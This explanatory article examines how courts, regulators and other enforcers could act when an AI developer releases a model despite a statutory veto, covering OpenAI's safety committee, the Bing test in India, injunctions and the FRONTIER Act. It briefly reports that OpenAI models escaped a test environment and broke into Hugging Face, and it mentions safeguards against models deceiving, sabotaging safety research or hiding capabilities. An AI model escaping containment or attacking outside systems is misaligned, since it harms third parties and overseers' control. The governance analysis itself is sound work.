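# Enforcing a statutory veto on an AI model release after the developer ships anyway

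## What a release veto is and what it means to defy one

A release veto is a safety committee's legal power to forbid the release of a particular AI model. Under a statutory veto, a law creates the committee, keeps it independent of the developer and obliges the developer to obey its decision. A company that releases the model while a veto is in force breaches that obligation. Courts, regulators and prosecutors, rather than the committee, must then deal with a release that has already happened.

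An AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer can therefore defy a veto in different ways, such as selling access to the model or posting its weights online.

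No enacted law appears to contain such a veto. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, is in force. Under it, a developer faces penalties for failing to follow its own published safety framework, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who monitor OpenAI's governance. But SB 53 gives no outside committee the power to review a finished model and refuse its release.

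### Requests, company policies and vetoes

A government without a veto can still ask a developer to delay a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. A company that depends on government goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. But a request creates no legal duty, so a court would have nothing to enforce if the company refused.

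A company's own policy can also keep a model off the market. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). As with a veto, the model existed but nobody could use it, though OpenAI was free to reverse its own decision at any time.

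It could also change the policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and this is the one that carries legal penalties. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. For example, it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model further once it reaches certain critical capabilities.

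To enforce a veto, the state must prove that the veto was in force, that it bound the company and that the company released the model. The state does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the committee has already made that judgment. The company can still argue that the committee exceeded its powers or followed a bad procedure, and a well-funded company surely would, but that dispute is narrower than a trial over how a model might be misused.

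### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The closest existing arrangement is inside a company, OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of which concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee had four members at the time, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee the year before.

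The committee's formal power is broad. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it can make the company take safety precautions or stop a release altogether, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power in almost the same words. Kolter put it more mildly in the interview with O'Brien, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

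Several legal ties make this more than a policy. The corporation and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The corporation's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on such matters, and forbids them to weigh the financial interests of stockholders. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. It has also made these promises to California in a document that neither side can end without the other's written consent. (The two sides together could end it, with no vote in any legislature, which is one way in which it falls short of a statute.)

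The California Attorney General's memorandum contains very little about breach. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no fine, no deadline for withdrawing a model and no sanction for an officer who ignores the committee. The commitments Delaware announced include no penalty either.

If the corporation released a model that the committee had halted, the nonprofit could sue on its contract or remove the directors responsible. The Attorney General could also go to court, but the only parties named in the memorandum are the Attorney General and the nonprofit. California's most direct claim would therefore be against the nonprofit, whose own committee had been defied, for failing to make the corporation obey. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the supervisory power similarly, as allowing the attorneys general to intervene if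 the nonprofit's directors leave in place corporate directors who undermine the mission, or if the committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. California also reserved all its rights and expressly relied on what OpenAI had told it, so a lawyer might argue that a serious breach reopens the state's consent to the whole reorganisation. It is uncertain how a court would receive that argument a year or more after the event.

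The first step in enforcement is the weakest. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards when the reorganisation took effect, so the nonprofit would almost be suing itself. The nonprofit also has money at stake. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued its shares in the corporation at about $130 billion, and the nonprofit has a right to more shares if the corporation's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on releases. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

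Some evidence has since emerged against that last point. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. The September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain therefore rates OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases. It rates the approval right only as "presumed compliant", because OpenAI has published nothing about the contract, including whether it is still in place. The 2024 document defining the committee's authority is also secret. The reviewers found no public sign that the committee, whose members all serve part-time, has any staff of its own. They are advocates working from public material, and the attorneys general have powers to ask for more. The company accepted the two requested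 delays, so they are little evidence of what would happen if it refused one.

Much of the review concerns an incident that arose from internal testing, so a veto over release would not have prevented it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The remit of OpenAI's committee covers development as well as deployment, though the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes. A statute that covered only release would be narrower than this private arrangement.

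### The Bing test in India

One company has reportedly already bypassed a release board. Microsoft and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, and Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the board's processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached them went to the board for review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this process.

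In late 2022, months before OpenAI launched GPT-4 publicly, Microsoft tested a chatbot built on it with Bing users in India. The fullest account is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint board.

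By late November 2022, more than two months before the Western launch, some users in the test were describing the chatbot's odd behaviour on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum, as Futurism's *Beta Busted* recounts. Fortune (2023) also reported that Indian users had apparently encountered the chatbot months before its behaviour made the front page of the New York Times. But Altman did not mention the test at an OpenAI board meeting, and the director Tasha McCauley heard of it informally afterwards. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes a second lapse from the same winter. Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

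Microsoft's account has changed over time. After Futurism ran its story, a spokesperson described "Sydney", the name the chatbot had used for itself, as an old code name for a chat feature, and seemed to confirm that testing had begun earlier than the public knew. The spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. After the New Yorker published its investigation, Microsoft confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam. That settles which model was tested, but not whether Microsoft thinks a limited test needed the board's approval. The company's 2023 statement about reviewing GPT-4 could still be accurate if the review came after the test.

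The published accounts mention no penalty for Microsoft. Altman lost his job for less than a week in 2023, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the nonprofit's board to fire him. The matter came up again at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman, but Musk's grievance was that the for-profit business had overshadowed the charity, not that a sign-off was missing.

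The Deployment Safety Board was a private arrangement between two companies, so the case cannot show how a statutory veto would fare, but it does show what gaps a badly drafted one would have. Nobody announced a release. Microsoft ran what it could call a test in one country, which a veto on general availability alone would not have covered. The disputed enhancements show that someone also has to decide when an altered model counts as a new one that needs fresh approval. The company that went ahead was the developer's partner, which had its own way to offer the model to users.

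### Three forms of release

How much of a release the developer can reverse depends mostly on who holds the weights. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut off one customer, one country or everyone. It can also widen access in stages, which is what the government wanted for GPT-5.6. The worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that even leading models can be taken offline after launch. The developer cannot retrieve answers that users have already saved, and a rival may have collected enough of them to train a new model, a practice called distillation.

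A developer may be less able to switch off copies run by cloud partners. By September 2026, Microsoft was selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its platform for business customers (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). Whether OpenAI could switch off a model there without Microsoft's help would depend on their contract and on who controls the servers and the model file. A few teams inside Microsoft had access to OpenAI's code and model weights, according to an older report carried in The Siasat Daily, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Under the 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence exists, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity in the same deal, so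 more companies may end up hosting OpenAI's models.

A partner can also be stricter than the developer. Microsoft limited xAI's Grok 4 to a private preview for selected customers after its testers reported "ugly" safety findings (Çıtak, 2025, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*). Either way, an order against the developer alone might leave a partner's copy running, so the law needs to cover the partner too.

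After an open-weight release, the developer no longer controls the copies people have downloaded. It can remove its own download page, stop issuing updates and perhaps sue people who break the licence, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer or reliably find out how many copies exist. Users also make derivative models by fine-tuning the weights (training them further on new data), compressing them or merging them with others, and the results circulate under new names. The developer can still withdraw the model, meaning end further supply from its own page, but it mostly cannot recall it, meaning get back or disable the copies already out.

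### The four jobs of a remedy

A remedy for a release that breaches a veto can stop the release, undo its effects, take away the developer's gain or deter the next breach, but a single order rarely does all four. Switching off a hosted model stops the release at once, but it doesn't affect a model that a rival has already distilled from it or recover the money the developer made in the meantime. A large fine may take away that money but leave the model running.

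Undoing the effects of a release is the hardest to define, because the effects differ so much in kind. They include copies of the weights, stored outputs, and any harm that users have done with the model's help. No order to a developer can reverse that harm.

The gain from defying a veto is also hard to measure. Revenue is fairly easy to count, but the Indian test suggests that a company may defy a board for other reasons. A trial like that brings in little or no income, but it provides early feedback from real users and perhaps a head start over competitors. Disgorgement, an order to give up the profit from a breach, would have recovered almost nothing in that case.

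Deterrence depends on the odds of a penalty as well as its size. Suppose a company expects to gain G from the breach and has a probability p of paying a penalty F. If it cares only about money, the penalty deters it only when p × F is greater than G. A penalty that only takes back the gain is therefore too small whenever the company might escape it. A company that stands to make $400 million, with an even chance of having to hand it all over, still comes out $200 million ahead on average. At those odds the penalty would have to exceed $800 million. This calculation matters more for published weights than for a hosted model, because the chance to stop the release may pass within hours and the threat has to work before anyone posts the file.

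## Who can bring the case, and what happens if the government will not

A company's chance of paying a penalty depends first on whether anyone asks a court to impose one. Whoever does so must have standing (the legal right to bring the case), find out about the release in time, and want to pursue it. Several of the possible enforcers have good reasons not to bring a case.

### The committee and the regulator

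The committee should learn of a public release within hours from the company's announcement, but it could miss a quiet trial in one country for months. Whether it can sue depends on the statute. In the US, the Justice Department conducts federal agencies' lawsuits unless Congress has provided otherwise, so a committee without such a provision could only ask the Attorney General to sue.

Congress has made exceptions that let an agency sue without the Justice Department, and a veto statute could copy them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, can use its own lawyers to seek an injunction. If it wants a civil penalty, it must usually offer the case to the Justice Department first, but it may sue on its own if the department has not acted within 45 days. Similar rules would let a release committee seek an urgent order immediately, and a reluctant Justice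 Department could delay a fine but not block it.

A larger regulator has investigators and a budget, but it still depends heavily on what the company tells it. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* These deadlines help only if the company knows what has happened. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A public release is much harder to hide than an escape during testing, but a regulator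 would still need the company's records to show who approved it.

### State attorneys general

A state attorney general can usually sue in the public interest without showing that the state has lost anything. The Florida Attorney General used that power in June 2026 to sue OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law. The suit also names Altman and alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026).

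The Hugging Face incident suggests how fast these offices move. OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, and a group of states wrote to the company on 4 August. Fifteen states joined, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter, the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), linked to Reuters and Tom's Hardware for the facts, so the states seem to have known roughly what newspaper readers knew. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month.

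California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The suit came four months after the disclosure, which is fast for a case of this size but far too slow to stop a release.

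An attorney general may also have reasons to go easy on a local company. When California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025, the concessions it announced included a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated that promise, still sued the company a year later. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat, so a developer with allies in one party would still have to worry about attorneys general from the other.

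California's power over charities also gives it authority over OpenAI that it lacks over most of OpenAI's rivals. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argues that this power applies to OpenAI's nonprofit even though it is a Delaware corporation. A veto statute that relied on charity law would not cover Google or Meta.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

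The closest thing to an SB 53 complaint about a release in breach came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in February 2026. The law, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance, had taken effect in January. OpenAI then released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman described as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework.

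For models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

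OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously and that the company should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

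The admission about measurement seems the most damaging part, since a company that cannot measure autonomy well is poorly placed to rely on a model's lack of it. But OpenAI wrote the framework and has to apply it, so a court might accept its reading if that reading is plausible. Under a veto, the main question would be whether the committee had cleared GPT-5.3-Codex.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not since announced a case over the model. In the autumn it said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The title page of its November complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53, and the suit concerns testing.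 SB 53 could still matter in that case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties in court. A watchdog group can read a framework and publish its objections within days, as the Midas Project did, but it then has to wait for the Attorney General to act.

### Shareholders, injured people and rivals

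A shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. Under Delaware law, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make the company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. A recorded veto would make it fairly easy to prove that the directors knew. The shareholder must have owned shares at the time, and must either ask the board to sue or show why asking would be futile. At a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a suit over the company's public mission also requires a 2% stake or, if the company is listed, $2 million in shares if that is less.

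Shareholder suits are slow. Boeing's shareholders sued after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 and settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Shareholders may also not want to sue, because a forbidden release that succeeds raises the value of their shares.

People whom a model has injured have a stronger motive and a clearer right to sue, but they can do so only after the harm. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week to launch GPT-4o. The launch was in May 2024, two years before the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, alleging that ChatGPT had worsened a stalker's delusions. A veto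 would help such plaintiffs, who now have to reconstruct what a company's safety staff thought, but they would still have to prove that the model caused their injury.

Advocacy groups are trying to sue before the next accident. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same state law as Bonta's suit. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association meet that test by counting the staff time it had spent countering an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to make a similar argument, but the companies will surely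 contest it.

A rival developer is in some ways the best-placed private enforcer. It tests competitors' models as soon as they appear, can afford lawyers, and loses sales to a company that ignores a veto the rival would have obeyed. But it may decide not to sue for fear of a countersuit over its own releases.

Congress could let more people sue. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting diligently. But federal courts require a concrete injury even where Congress has authorised the suit, and if a model has not yet hurt anyone, there may be nobody who can show one. The False Claims Act avoids that problem by letting an insider sue in the government's name for a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30%. A similar rule would suit AI companies, where employees know about a release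 that violates the veto before anyone else does. But the Justice Department can ask the court to dismiss the insider's case, and courts generally agree.

### When the executive favours the developer

The US government has already declined to enforce a ban on a digital product. In 2024 Congress forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law. The Supreme Court upheld it two days before the deadline. On 20 January President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that order until a deal closed a year later. Attorney General Pam Bondi told companies such as Apple and Google in letters that they had incurred no liability. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores in February 2025.

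If the government declines to enforce the veto, a court is unlikely to order it to. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. In 1973, it had also held that a private citizen has no legal interest in the prosecution of someone else.

A release that violates the veto is unlawful even if the government declines to enforce it. The government usually has five years to seek a federal civil penalty or charge a federal crime. That is longer than a presidential term, so a developer that relied on a friendly president could still face a case under the next one. In her letters, Bondi went further than non-enforcement and gave up the government's claims. It is doubtful that an attorney general can give up claims over conduct that has not happened yet.

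A settlement is safer for the company. The Justice Department can sue, agree on a small payment and obtain a judgment that bars the department from suing over the same breach again. In antitrust cases, the public can comment on a proposed settlement, and a judge must then decide whether it serves the public interest before approving it. A veto statute could require the same and give the committee a right to be heard.

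A presidential pardon can end criminal liability. The president can grant one once the offence has been committed, even before charges are filed, so a pardon could come on the day of the release. Companies can be pardoned too. In March 2025 Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, two months after a court fined it $100 million. A president can also pardon criminal contempt, but probably can't cancel the mounting fines that a court uses to make a party obey. A president can't pardon state crimes or cancel what a company owes to injured people, which is a good reason for a federal veto statute to leave state law in place.

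A president who disliked a veto might also be able to replace the committee's members with people who would lift it. Presidents used to need a good reason to dismiss the heads of many agencies, but the Supreme Court ended those protections in June 2026. The company might still owe a penalty for the days before the veto was lifted, but the new members would be unlikely to seek one.

The ruling also affects regulators. According to Duball, reports of an FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers appeared a day before California announced its subpoena, while companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. The FTC's commissioners would now pursue such an investigation knowing that the president could dismiss them. A state committee would be safer from the president but more exposed to Congress, which can override state law.

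### The FRONTIER Act's single federal route

The leading federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would limit who can act in Washington and displace several state laws. A bipartisan group of representatives introduced it in July 2026. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one, according to Barmann.

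The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Section 8 makes this order the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a developer's model on that ground. Another law can authorize such a restriction only if it expressly refers to Section 8. Any other restriction is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to have a court declare it so.

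There is good reason for this clause, because without it an administration could punish a company it disliked by calling its model dangerous and using whatever law was available. Under the bill, the Secretary has to give reasons in writing, offer a hearing and prove the case there, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The clause would also help developers resist informal pressure. If it had been in force and the request to slow GPT-5.6 had rested on imminent catastrophic risk, OpenAI could have cited it and asked for a formal order.

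The drawback is that if the Secretary does not act, the rest of the federal government cannot either. The President can dismiss the Secretary at will, so the clause limits how a president can restrict a model but does little to stop a president from leaving it unrestricted. A safety committee that Congress had created earlier would lose its veto over imminent catastrophic risks, unless its statute referred to section 8. Even after the Secretary has issued an order, only the US Attorney General, another presidential appointee, can go to court to enforce it.

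Oddly, the bill allows wider enforcement of its transparency and independent-assessment rules. State attorneys general who opt in can sue over breaches of these rules, though they must normally notify the US Attorney General. If the US Attorney General sues over the same breaches, the state's case stops and resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement could therefore probably end the state's case too, but the state can proceed if the federal government does nothing.

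The argument about arbitrary orders supports limiting who can issue an order much more than it supports limiting who can enforce one, because by the time of enforcement the Secretary has made the finding and the developer has had a chance to contest it. Letting states enforce final orders, under the same notice rule, would add a second enforcer without giving anyone new power to restrict a model. The Justice Department might object that a state could disrupt delicate talks with a developer. A short waiting period would partly address this objection, but if the weights have been published, even a short wait could make the order pointless.

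Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside assessment and incident reporting. Outside assessment includes any requirement to obtain outside approval before releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. A release veto fits that description almost exactly, so a state could probably not create one.

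The word "new" leaves it somewhat unclear whether the bill would displace laws already in force, but its sponsors list SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would displace. Supporters can fairly reply that a developer should not need permission from fifty committees, any of which could in practice block a model nationwide.

States would keep their general laws and could still protect children from AI and regulate how businesses use it. Bonta's suit would probably survive on that basis, though OpenAI might argue that an injunction about testing amounts to a new obligation. Until Congress passes such a bill, the administration has weaker tools. Brookings describes a "punitive executive order" meant to discourage states from making AI policy, but an executive order cannot repeal SB 53.

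### Developers abroad

A court may have jurisdiction over a foreign developer but no way to make it obey. Courts rarely collect another country's fines, so the judge has to find something within the court's reach, such as a bank account, an employee, a related company or the network that carries the service.

Brazil used nearly all of these in 2024 against X, Elon Musk's social network. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and in August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. That left X with no representative in Brazil to receive orders or answer for disobeying them.

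Moraes was already fining X, and he froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, to secure payment. On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X nationwide and threatened to fine people 50,000 reais a day if they reached it through a virtual private network (VPN). He also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that instruction within hours. Starlink at first refused to block X while its accounts were frozen, but later complied. In September the court took about 18 million reais (about $3 million) from the accounts of X and Starlink.

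X briefly became reachable again in mid-September after it changed how it routed its traffic. In response, Moraes fined X a further 5 million reais a day. By early October X had blocked the accounts, named a new representative and paid about 28.6 million reais in all. The judge let it return on 8 October.

The fines were small relative to Musk's wealth, and X had ignored them for months, so the loss of a large market probably did more to change the company's position. The frozen accounts mattered because they brought a second business, Starlink, into the dispute. Freezing them was also the most contested step, since Starlink was a separate company with other shareholders. A veto statute could settle this issue in advance by binding a developer's affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would. It could also require every foreign developer to keep a local representative, as the EU's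 AI Act already does for many providers of general-purpose models.

This approach should work reasonably well against a foreign company that sells access to a hosted model, because the company has paying customers to lose and a court can order payment firms, cloud partners and internet providers to cut it off. A foreign laboratory that gives its weights away may have no local revenue, staff or affiliate, though a court could still act against local companies that host the model for others.

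## Court orders to stop a release

A company that ignores a release veto has broken a statute but has not yet disobeyed a court. The enforcer's first task is to get an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. If the company then disobeys the injunction, a judge can fine it every day until it complies, or send its officers to prison.

### From emergency order to final injunction

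Getting a US federal court to stop a release normally takes three steps. The enforcer first files its case and, on the same day, asks for a temporary restraining order, which freezes the situation until the judge can hear both sides fully. A judge can sign the order within hours if sworn evidence shows that serious harm would occur before the company could respond. An order issued without notice to the company expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for the same period again.

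The next step is a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. Both sides file evidence, and the judge usually holds a hearing within a few weeks. The company can appeal the injunction immediately. If the enforcer wins at trial, it can ask for a permanent injunction, but in a large commercial case the trial may be years away. Federal rules let the judge combine the trial with the preliminary hearing. That would suit a veto case, since a few documents may prove that the committee forbade the release and the company went ahead.

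The Supreme Court set out the usual test for a preliminary injunction in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008). The party seeking the order must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. When the government seeks the order, the last two requirements largely merge. For a permanent injunction, the enforcer must have won the case and must also show that money would not be an adequate remedy.

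Developers face the same test when they want a court to suspend a law. In March 2026 Elon Musk's xAI tried to stop California from enforcing a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge refused because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win. A developer that sued to suspend a veto would also have to show, with specific evidence, that it was likely to win.

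### Irreparable harm

Irreparable harm is harm that a later payment cannot put right. It is easy to argue before an open-weight release, because once the developer posts the weights, strangers copy them and no court can recover the copies. Judges regularly accept this reasoning in cases about trade secrets and confidential documents.

The enforcer may still have trouble showing that harm is "likely". In Winter, the Supreme Court rejected a looser standard that required only a possibility of harm. If the committee vetoed a model because it saw a 2% chance that someone would use the model to cause a disaster, the company's lawyers would point out that the disaster is very unlikely by the committee's own estimate. The enforcer could reply that the relevant harm is the spread of a dangerous file, which is almost certain, or that a judge should weigh the size of a disaster along with its probability.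 Some judges would probably agree, but relying on that would be risky.

The argument for an injunction is much harder to make after the weights are published. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and the company will argue that an order against it would prevent very little because thousands of other people already have the weights.

A federal judge in Seattle rejected a similar argument in 2018. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had posted plans for 3D-printed guns after the State Department agreed to allow it. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to block the department's decision. Judge Robert Lasnik issued a restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction in August, although more than a thousand people had reportedly downloaded plans for a rifle by then. He reasoned that a file that is hard to find online does less harm than the same file on a well-known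 public site.

That reasoning is weaker for model weights. Popular sites would probably carry copies of a leading model within a day, and the skilled people who most worry a safety committee would have little trouble finding one. An injunction could still stop the developer from supplying or supporting the model. The problem hardly arises with a hosted model, because ordering the developer to stop running it would end the continuing harm.

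### How a statute can change the test

Judges must apply the ordinary test unless Congress has clearly directed otherwise. The Supreme Court held this in Starbucks v. McKinney (2024), where the federal labour board wanted a lenient test for an order to reinstate workers whom Starbucks had fired during a union campaign. The FTC's statute is more helpful to the enforcer, since it requires the judge to weigh the equities and the agency's chance of winning but doesn't mention irreparable harm.

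A judge may also find a breach and still decline to stop it. During training in the 1970s, the US Navy dropped bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico without the permit required by the Clean Water Act. The trial judge told the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue in the meantime, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that he had the discretion to do so. A developer might likewise ask to keep its model running while it negotiates with the committee.

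In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The Court concluded that the Endangered Species Act did not allow judges to weigh the cost of the dam against the survival of a species. To bind judges as firmly, a veto statute would need to say that a judge "shall" rather than "may" order the company to comply.

State courts have their own rules. In California, if a public body is enforcing a law that expressly provides for injunctions and will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The California Supreme Court adopted that presumption in 1983, in a dispute over a waste company's permit. A defendant can rebut it by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, as a developer with millions of paying users would try to do.

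### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would shorten the process considerably. Section 8 of the text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order without going to court first, based only on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the risk was too imminent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days.

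The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If the developer asked on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. If the developer asked on day 1, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse at most a week later. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A missed deadline could therefore let the developer put the model back on the market. A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly.

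Apart from constitutional claims, no judge could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse and issued nothing further, no court would ever decide whether the bill had authorised it. A Secretary who disliked a company could use this to keep its product off the market for about six weeks. That seems a serious drawback of acting quickly, and a quick hearing before a judge would reduce it.

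The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The order stays in force during the challenge, and the judge can suspend it only after finding it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so showing that it was expensive would not be enough.

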